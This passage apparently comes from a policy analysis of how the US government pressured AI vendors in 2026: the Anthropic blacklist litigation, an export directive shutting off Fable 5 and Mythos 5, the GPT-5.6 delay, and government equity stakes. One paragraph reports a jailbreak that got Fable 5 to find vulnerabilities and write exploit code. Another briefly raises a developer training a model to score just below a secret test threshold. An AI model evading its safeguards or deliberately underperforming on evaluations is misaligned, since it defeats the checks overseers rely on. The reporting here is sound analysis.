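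Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that a contractor must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her reading seems better suited to the law's purpose. Every software company shapes what its product will do, so the majority's definition could cover almost any supplier. The National Law Review gives the example of a firm that can cut off customers who do not pay. An agency head must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security, but courts rarely second-guess such findings.

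### The request for a rehearing

The administration was divided over Anthropic. On 3 September, Curi (2026) reported a split between the Pentagon and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Since April, other parts of the government had been discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities.

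Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the panel's decision. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes its argument that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the petition also objected that the majority had excused the lack of prior notice by reasoning that notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

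Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to reject it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

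In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In a television interview on 20 November, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael showed no sign of softening and said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. These limits are much broader than the two bans the courts had considered.

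### What a government can do to a vendor that refuses

Unless a higher court changes them, the two rulings leave a government with these options.

| Action | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Decline to buy, or end a contract | Lawful, unless the aim is to punish protected speech |
| Require "all lawful uses" from every vendor | Neither court held it unlawful |
| Exclude the vendor from an agency's systems and from contractors' work for that agency | Lawful under § 4713 without proof of bad motive, and without prior notice if the need is urgent |
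| Designate the vendor under § 3252 | Only for a risk of hostile sabotage or subversion, according to Judge Lin |
| Ban the vendor across the government for criticising it | Unconstitutional, according to Judge Lin |
| Order contractors to cut all ties with the vendor | Unlawful, as the government conceded |

The third option could achieve much of what the unlawful ones were meant to achieve. Any agency head can use § 4713, so a president could ask each to make a separate finding against the same vendor. Each agency head would have to give written reasons. The vendor could seek review, but only in the D.C. Circuit, where the panel's reading of "manipulate" would apply.

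An exclusion can also spread beyond government work without an order requiring it. The standard clause forbids contractors to use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether this covers, for instance, a human resources program that indirectly supports the work, and predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. If many do, Anthropic will suffer some of the harm of a secondary boycott, but courts will have no boycott order to strike down.

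Lyskawa (2026) says in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. A vendor that refuses in private may avoid being made an example of, but other vendors will not learn that it refused.

Neither court found that anyone had used these powers to stay in office. The department's wish for dependable suppliers is enough to explain the clause, but it explains the boycott less easily. A faction could use the same legal powers against a vendor that refused to help it.

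Anthropic remained able to refuse. Its leaders stayed free and kept their jobs, and its Nasdaq listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, a record for a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Anthropic had a large commercial business, and Judge Lin had suspended the boycott within a month. A smaller vendor that depended on defence work might have given in before any court ruled.

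## Export controls, release approvals and investigations as leverage

The Department of War could hurt Anthropic only as a customer and by frightening its other customers, whereas a regulator can stop a vendor from supplying anyone. Legislatures grant these powers for particular purposes, such as keeping weapons technology from foreign armies. An official turns such a power into leverage by using it to obtain something else. This works when a company needs an approval, or needs an investigation to end, and the official can decide either way without explaining why.

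In July 1971, President Nixon and his aide Charles Colson discussed using an antitrust suit against the three television networks as leverage over their coverage of him. In a White House recording made public in 1997, Nixon said he wanted to keep the suit as a threat if that would improve the coverage more than filing it would. The Justice Department sued in 1972, and its case may have had merit, but a well-founded case can also serve as leverage.

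### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

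Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without describing the threat.

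The order came by letter at 5:21 p.m. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore shut off every customer. National Law Review (2026) points out that checking logins would not have been enough, because many businesses build Claude into their own software, which may pass on a foreign employee's request automatically.

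The government feared that hostile actors would bypass the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. That fear had some basis, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. Another explanation is that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this claim rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised it with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

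Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed the danger. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that applying the directive's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

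### Why Commerce called access an export

Under US export rules, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, their employer may need the same licence as for sending the designs to China. The Commerce Department extended the idea to anyone who uses an AI model.

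*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that the deemed-export rule covers access to Fable. The rule covers only the "release" of technology or source code, and a person who prompts Fable gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation. But the rules exempt ordinary compiled software from the deemed-export category, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

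The department's past advice also counts against it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), three department opinions between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and a bill before Congress would give the department the missing power to control such use. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his restrictions covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The suit will be hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. The customer must instead show that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

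If the department's theory is right, it applies to every American vendor, since all of them have foreign users and most have foreign staff. The department could send each one a separate, confidential letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications.

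### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell officials about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models.

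Anthropic says it promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on attackers, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this extended work it had been doing for nearly two years. It also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique Amazon had found more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extraordinarily strong. If they thought so of the old ones, it is hard to see why a worldwide shutdown was necessary.

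Nearly all of these concessions concern security, and none affected Anthropic's two bans or its lawsuits against the Department of War. So the government mainly used an export power to obtain safety commitments that Congress had not required. The episode still shows how well the method works, because Anthropic changed its safeguards within 18 days, before any court had ruled on the directive. It is disputed whether the Defense Production Act can make a vendor change a model. Anthropic had also filed to list its shares, and Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would have to take into account the government's ability to switch off the company's products.

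### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model it had ready that month, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI announced on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that there would be about 20 partners and that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The Information reported that he had said complying was the best way to reach a broad release soon.

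OpenAI followed the procedure but objected to it in a public statement, writing that it did not want such an arrangement to become "the long-term default", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. It argued that delay kept good tools from the people who defend computer systems. The government wanted time to test whether GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities that foreign militaries might exploit. That is a reason to test before release, because withdrawing a model later would not undo what attackers had already learned from it.

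The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI released it on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." That was formally correct, because Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that declined a request, and an unnamed source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing without approval.

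The order sets up a voluntary review, and no approval rule binds all frontier developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the review works. Security agencies build a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Developers who take part then give the government any model that meets the standard for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", organisations chosen under unpublished criteria.

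Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios reported that the White House chose to show it only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and it was still unpublished in September. There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That argument is weaker for the rules on who must submit what and who gets early access. Stan adds that officials largely left developers of open models out of the preview (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

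Participation in the review is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid it. An administration official had already said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government.

Officials also asked developers not to share new models before release with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, but reversed the decision in October, according to the Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This request was less obviously connected to American security, though a government might reasonably want to limit who sees a dangerous model early. It would also have deprived the public of an outside check on what American officials and vendors told them.

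### A share of chip revenue

The chip industry offers a clearer example of a government trading permission for money. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and told AMD the same about a similar product. The department said it was concerned that the chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July officials said they would grant the licences. In August both companies agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from those sales. Trump said that he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

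Banning chip sales to China and allowing them can each be defended on security grounds. A ban slows China's military use of AI, while selling an older chip may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Neither argument explains the payment, because giving the Treasury a share of the revenue does not make a chip less dangerous in Chinese hands. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Later that August, Nvidia reported that officials expected at least 15 per cent of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. The companies had little reason to sue, because they preferred keeping 85 per cent of the revenue to losing the sales.

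The money was for the public treasury, so the deal is not evidence that a faction was seeking power. But an official who can ask a company for 15 per cent of revenue can also ask it for a donation or a change to a product, and the company has the same incentive to agree.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law, and it has an ordinary reason to look at these companies, because they make claims about safety and privacy that customers cannot check, and the law forbids deceptive claims. It also investigated AI companies under President Biden, and in January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent to explain their investments and partnerships.

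An inquiry can burden a company long before any charge. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents without a court order, but it needs a court to enforce the demand. In August 2025 a federal judge stopped it from enforcing one against Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because she thought the commission was probably retaliating for the group's reporting on Musk's platform X. Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democratic members that March, which removed the colleagues most likely to object. None of this shows a bad motive in the AI inquiry. Outsiders cannot tell whether the commission is looking for deception or for leverage without knowing what it asked each developer for.

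### Signs that separate regulation from leverage

Five features make it hard to use a regulatory power for anything other than its intended purpose. Published criteria let a company know in advance what it must do. Equal treatment stops officials from singling out critics. Written reasons give a court something to check, a time limit stops officials from withholding a permission indefinitely to extract concessions, and an appeal lets someone outside the agency decide. The Biden administration's October 2022 rule on advanced chips serves as a comparison.

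| Case | Published criteria | Equal treatment | Written reasons | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, 2022 | Yes | All exporters of covered chips | Yes | None | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Fable and Mythos directive | No | One company | Laws cited, threat not described | None | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6 delay | No | Milder than for Anthropic | None published | None announced | No formal order to appeal |
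| Voluntary framework | Classified or unpublished | Participants only | Unknown | 30 days | Unknown |
| Chip revenue share | No | Both companies paid 15 per cent | None for the payment | None announced | Companies agreed |
| FTC inquiry | General law on deception | Several companies, scope unclear | Unknown | None | Commission, then courts |

A poor row is a warning, not proof. The Fable directive does badly on nearly every count, and Anthropic was suing the government at the time. But several companies had raised the alarm, officials asked OpenAI for a delay two weeks later, and officials also said that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Officials' haste in response to a real fear explains most of this. The missing reasons matter because others could have used them to test that explanation. The revenue deal treated both companies alike but still fails, because the payment had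 nothing to do with the purpose of the licence.

An emergency does not justify the absence of all five. In August 2022 the Biden administration also began with private letters, which told Nvidia and AMD to seek licences for their best AI chips. Six weeks later it published a rule with technical thresholds that applied to everyone. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could do the same for AI models by listing the capabilities that concern it. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

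## Government stakes and shared investors across AI companies

A regulator loses much of its leverage once it has granted a permission or closed an investigation, but a government that owns part of a company keeps its leverage for as long as it holds the shares. What a faction could do with that leverage depends on the rights attached to the shares.

Ownership can give an investor income, through dividends or a rising share price, and information that outsiders never see, such as board papers. It can also give the investor a say in who runs the company, through votes or a board seat, and a veto over particular decisions. An investor may have any of these without the others. For example, Sberbank's golden share in Yandex cost one euro and carried a veto over large shareholdings.

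A faction benefits most from the votes and vetoes that come with a stake. Information also helps, because a director can learn which executives oppose a demand. Income mainly changes officials' incentives, because a state that owns shares in a vendor loses money if it ruins that vendor and may be tempted to favour it over rivals.

### The Intel deal

Intel, once the world's largest chipmaker, lost $19 billion in 2024. It was counting on subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports chip factories in the United States. The Biden administration had awarded it about $11 billion, and it had received $2.2 billion of that by the summer of 2025. The rest was in doubt because President Trump had told Congress to get rid of the Act.

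Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, later sued the board and the Commerce Department over what happened next. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, starts with a letter from Senator Tom Cotton about the Chinese investments of Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive. On 7 August 2025, the day after the letter became public, Trump posted that Tan must resign immediately. Tan went to the White House on 11 August. By Trump's account, he told Tan there that the United States should have 10 per cent of Intel, and Tan said he would consider it. Fortune (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job". But a letter that Tan later shared with the board did not mention any stake, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*

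On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's chief financial officer. According to board materials quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), he warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the board could refuse, but he could not predict the consequences. He said it should also consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", which might help Intel find customers. The directors approved the deal four days later.

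Intel issued 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, to the Commerce Department, and the government released $8.9 billion that it had already awarded. The department also received a warrant to buy another 4.9 per cent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's holding in its own chip-making business falls below 51 per cent before late August 2030.

Formally, the government got little besides income. Intel (2025) described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no special rights to information. The department must vote as Intel's directors recommend, with limited exceptions. The warrant makes selling the factories costly, which gives the government a mild form of veto. Paisner objects that the voting clause helped the directors personally by giving them a friendly block of votes at every shareholder meeting.

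The administration defended taking a stake in Intel by arguing that taxpayers should share in the gains from companies they subsidise. "We should get an equity stake for our money," said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The stake was worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a column hostile to the deal. The Commerce Department had a suit challenging the deal moved to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. The department argues that the CHIPS Act lets it make such transactions "as may be necessary". Intel's lawyers say that some negotiation took place and that the company got the rest of its grants at once.

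If the board materials are accurate, the government's power over Intel came from the grants it was withholding and from the attack on Tan. It used that power to obtain the shares, which give it little further power under the contract. Intel's lawyers were also in a weak position, because their firm, Skadden, had promised $100 million of free legal work in a March 2025 agreement with the same administration. Paisner alleges that this agreement conflicted with Skadden's duty to Intel, and that the board never discussed it.

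The government also bought stakes in companies under earlier presidents. Fortune (2025) reports that it put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis and took about 60 per cent of the company. President Obama's officials forced out the chief executive in March 2009 as a condition of further aid, but then promised to stay out of daily management. Although the government had enough votes to run the company, it chose to sell its stake, at a loss of about $10 billion. General Motors was close to bankruptcy, so it was even less able to refuse than Intel.

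### Small shares with large rights

A golden share gives its holder control with little or no money invested. Britain used them widely when it privatised state companies in the 1980s, and it still has one in Rolls-Royce to keep the engine maker out of foreign control.

The United States took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants. The company's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a mill in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that Trump would use the share to prevent this,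 and the company changed its plans. The threat of a veto reversed a commercial decision without any hearing or published reasons, although protecting jobs and steel capacity after a foreign takeover is an ordinary aim of government.

China has used small shareholdings more systematically. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. A similar purchase in 2020 had given the state a director at the main operating company of Weibo, a social network. In January 2023 the regulator-backed fund took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary. ByteDance has said that Chinese law required the stake in its subsidiary and that the stake does not affect the group's business abroad.

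| Holding | Income | Information | Votes or board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel | 9.9% of the shares | No special rights | Votes, mostly cast as the board recommends | None, but the warrant discourages selling the factories |
| US government in US Steel | None | Through one director | One director | Relocation, some plant closures and other matters |
| Chinese state bodies in ByteDance's subsidiary | 1% of the shares | Through one director | One of three directors | Reported over content |

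The same regulator holds shares in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, two competitors that are now among China's main AI developers. These subsidiaries run video, news and similar services, and it is unclear whether the rights attached to the shares extend to AI models. The Chinese state could already compel both companies by other means, but the shares also give it a person inside each company who hears of decisions before they are carried out.

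### Proposals for stakes in the AI developers

The US government had stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In an October article carried by Mint, the Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals and put the total at around $30 billion. Its count differs because it counted agreements instead of companies and included rights to buy shares later. Most of the deals are in chips, minerals and quantum computing, and neither account lists a stake in a frontier AI developer.

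The legal basis for the government's stakes is uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations says the administration relies on the Defense Production Act, the CHIPS Act and other supply-chain laws, which earlier governments used for grants and loans. It calls the shift to taking shares potentially illegal. By contrast, Congress authorised the bank rescues of 2008. The Council also faults the administration for disclosing little about how the deals work.

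Plans for public stakes in AI developers emerged in June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed talks about letting the public become "a partner with the companies". According to CNBC, White House officials had by then been discussing the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for over a year. OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that could pay dividends to households. In July, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5 per cent of its shares to such a fund.

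The case for the plan is that people who lose work to AI should share in any enormous profits it brings to a few companies. Its effect on the companies' power to refuse government demands would depend on terms that nobody has published. A fund with non-voting shares and independent managers would receive income but have little influence over the companies. But if the president could dismiss the managers, and they held votes and a right to information in every leading developer, he would have one channel into all of them. Households would also have a financial reason to want the vendors to stay on good terms with him. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also notes that the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating companies it partly owned.

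Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed in June that the public take 50 per cent of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to give it a much larger part of the wealth. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. A half share with ordinary votes would let the government block any shareholder decision and probably choose much of the board. An elected government might use that power to impose safety rules or protect workers, but a faction that later won control of the government would inherit the votes in all of these companies at once.

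Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations with Anthropic, made the clearest objection to government stakes from inside the administration. Asked on 16 September whether the government should own parts of AI companies, he answered, "I hope not", according to BOL News. He did not want government "in the middle" of some of the world's largest businesses, though he also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. Michael had been willing to blacklist a vendor over its contract terms, so his objection was to government ownership, not to government pressure in general.

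In October, Anthropic instead pledged 5 per cent of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval, to a public benefit fund that it would own. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the board could transfer another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. This arrangement gives the state no votes, but it leaves the company to decide who benefits.

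The US government may next take a stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use. In a CNBC interview on 23 November, just after the White House helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, Trump said he would have "loved" a stake but did not want to be sued. He added that it was probably not too late. On 1 December, Semafor quoted senior officials as saying that such remarks "should be taken seriously". Trump had not proposed a stake to Nvidia by then, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026), and nobody had named a size or price.

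The government already receives income from Nvidia without owning a stake in it. In December 2025 it raised its share of revenue from some chip sales to China to 25 per cent, up from the 15 per cent agreed that August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. A stake would give it a second financial interest in the export rules it writes. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) also points to a personal interest, since Trump's latest disclosure lists purchases of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments without his direction. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Cato's analyst expects them to investigate the government's stakes in 2027.

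### Who already invests in and supplies several vendors

Investments by private companies have connected the vendors far more closely than any government stake has. The table covers three American developers, using figures mostly from company statements and filings between 2025 and early 2026. Later funding rounds and Anthropic's listing in November 2026 will have changed the percentages.

| Company or fund | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
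|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion investment agreed in February 2026; chips | Up to $10 billion agreed in November 2025; chips | Investor; chips |
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025; cloud | Up to $5 billion agreed in November 2025; cloud | Offers its models to customers |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion agreed in February 2026; cloud and chips | $8 billion by the end of 2024, with more since; cloud and chips | None known |
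| Google | Cloud | About 14% in early 2025; cloud and chips | Bought into SpaceX in 2015 |
| SoftBank | About 11% in December 2025 | None known | None known |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Investor | Investor | Investor |
| Qatar Investment Authority | None known | Investor | Investor |

The overlap extends to chipmaking. SoftBank agreed to buy $2 billion of Intel shares in August 2025, and Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion in September. Both became shareholders alongside the US government. Intel (2025) told investors that Nvidia's purchase came with no special rights to govern the company or receive information.

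Large investments in AI vendors often come with few voting rights. In 2025, court documents showed that Google had no voting rights or board seats at Anthropic and could not own more than 15 per cent of the company. Amazon's preferred shares in Anthropic were also non-voting. Microsoft's position at OpenAI is stronger, mainly because a contract licenses OpenAI's models and products to it until 2032. A government that wanted those models might find it easier to approach Microsoft than OpenAI.

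Staff of the Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. A large investment also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic when it called officials about the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the export-control directive.

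The Gulf funds give foreign governments a financial interest in the vendors. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs MGX, which has invested in all three developers and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026. These minority stakes do not let Abu Dhabi direct the vendors, but a vendor that expects to need more money next year may hesitate to offend an investor that can supply it. The Emirates need American permission to import advanced chips, so an American official could put indirect pressure on a vendor through its investors.

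### From one supplier to several customers

If a vendor refuses a demand from officials, they could speak instead to the company that rents it computers, which may also have military contracts and a merger awaiting approval. That company could then find the vendor in breach of its terms, raise its prices, or put the vendor last in line for new capacity. The vendor could not easily prove that the government was behind it, and a court would have no government order to review.

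Something close to this happened in December 2010, when WikiLeaks was publishing secret American diplomatic cables and renting space on Amazon's servers. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the homeland security committee, contacted Amazon, and it stopped hosting the site within about a day. Lieberman then called on other companies to do the same. Amazon denied acting because of a government inquiry and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material it had no right to. Political pressure and the breach of terms are both plausible explanations, and outsiders could not tell which was decisive.

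How quickly such pressure works depends on the supplier. A cloud company can switch off a customer in minutes. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the chips already installed would keep running, and the vendor would fall behind over months as its rivals installed newer chips. Pressure on Nvidia would therefore be too slow for a faction facing an election in three weeks, which would need to use the cloud companies instead.

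An AI vendor that uses several suppliers is harder for any one of them to stop. Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI has spread its work across several clouds. But the vendors largely use the same suppliers, so although each depends less on Microsoft or Amazon, the group is hardly more independent. The Taiwanese company TSMC also manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so using all three still leaves a vendor dependent on TSMC.

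The suppliers have reasons to resist, since they would lose revenue and the value of their shares, and other customers might stop trusting them. They are also far larger than most vendors and can afford long lawsuits. A supplier that has a firm contract and is willing to go to court might protect several vendors at once. In the model of a shared lever, the suppliers' resistance would lower *q*, the chance that a single lever moves everyone.

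### What common ownership measures

Economists have studied shared investors for a different reason. If the same people own two competing companies, they lose on one what they gain when the other takes its customers, so they may prefer the two to compete less. Economists express this motive as a weight, the value that firm *j* places on a dollar of firm *k*'s profit compared with a dollar of its own:

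weight of *k* in *j* = Σ (control in *j* × share in *k*) ÷ Σ (control in *j* × share in *j*)

Each sum runs over all investors. "Control" means an investor's influence over the firm's decisions, and "share" means its part of the profits. For example, one investor might own 10 per cent of both firms and another 20 per cent of *j* alone. If control is proportional to shares and small holders are ignored, the numerator is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.05. The weight is therefore 0.2, so if *j*'s managers served these owners, they would value a dollar earned by *k* as much as 20 cents earned by *j*.

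The result is sensitive to its assumptions. In the same example, firm *k* has only one large investor, and *k*'s weight on *j* comes out at 1, as though the two firms had merged. Few people would expect a 10 per cent shareholder to have that effect. The result also depends on votes, since an investor with no control in *j* adds nothing to either sum. The evidence is also contested. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared investors had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but economists who later reworked the airline data found no such effect.

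Even an accurate weight would measure only a vendor's motive to compete less, not whether an investor could order it to retrain a model or cut off a newspaper. If the government owned 5 per cent of two developers, and one other investor owned 25 per cent of the first, the first developer's weight on the second would be about 0.04. If the government's share were 1 per cent, the weight would be close to zero, even if that share came with a board seat and a veto.

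## Pressure on chief executives and boards

Officials can influence a company without owning shares in it or giving it an order, because the people who run it depend on official decisions. For example, a vendor may be waiting for an export licence while prosecutors investigate one of its customers. An official can telephone the chief executive and ask for a favour without mentioning the licence or the investigation. The chief executive, aware of both, grants the favour and presents it as a business decision, so a judge has no order to review. Americans call this jawboning, whether the official threatens or only asks.

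President Kennedy put pressure on several steel companies at once in 1962. On 10 April US Steel raised its prices, days after the steelworkers had accepted a modest pay settlement that the White House had encouraged to hold down inflation. Several large competitors followed the next day. Kennedy had no power to set steel prices, but he denounced the companies on television, the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon began moving orders to producers that had not raised their prices. US Steel withdrew its increase within 72 hours.

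Officials also make informal requests for good reasons, for instance when they warn a vendor that spies are trying to steal its model weights. A harmless request and a veiled threat can use the same words, and telling them apart depends largely on what the official could do to the company.

### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

President Trump's intervention at Nvidia in November 2026 is unusually well documented, mainly because he boasted about it. The case shows influence over a board, but Nvidia's business is chips, and nobody is known to have asked it to change an AI model.

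In October the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at an Nvidia customer called Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been having an affair with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (they are not related). China denies the allegation. Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November, and Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive.

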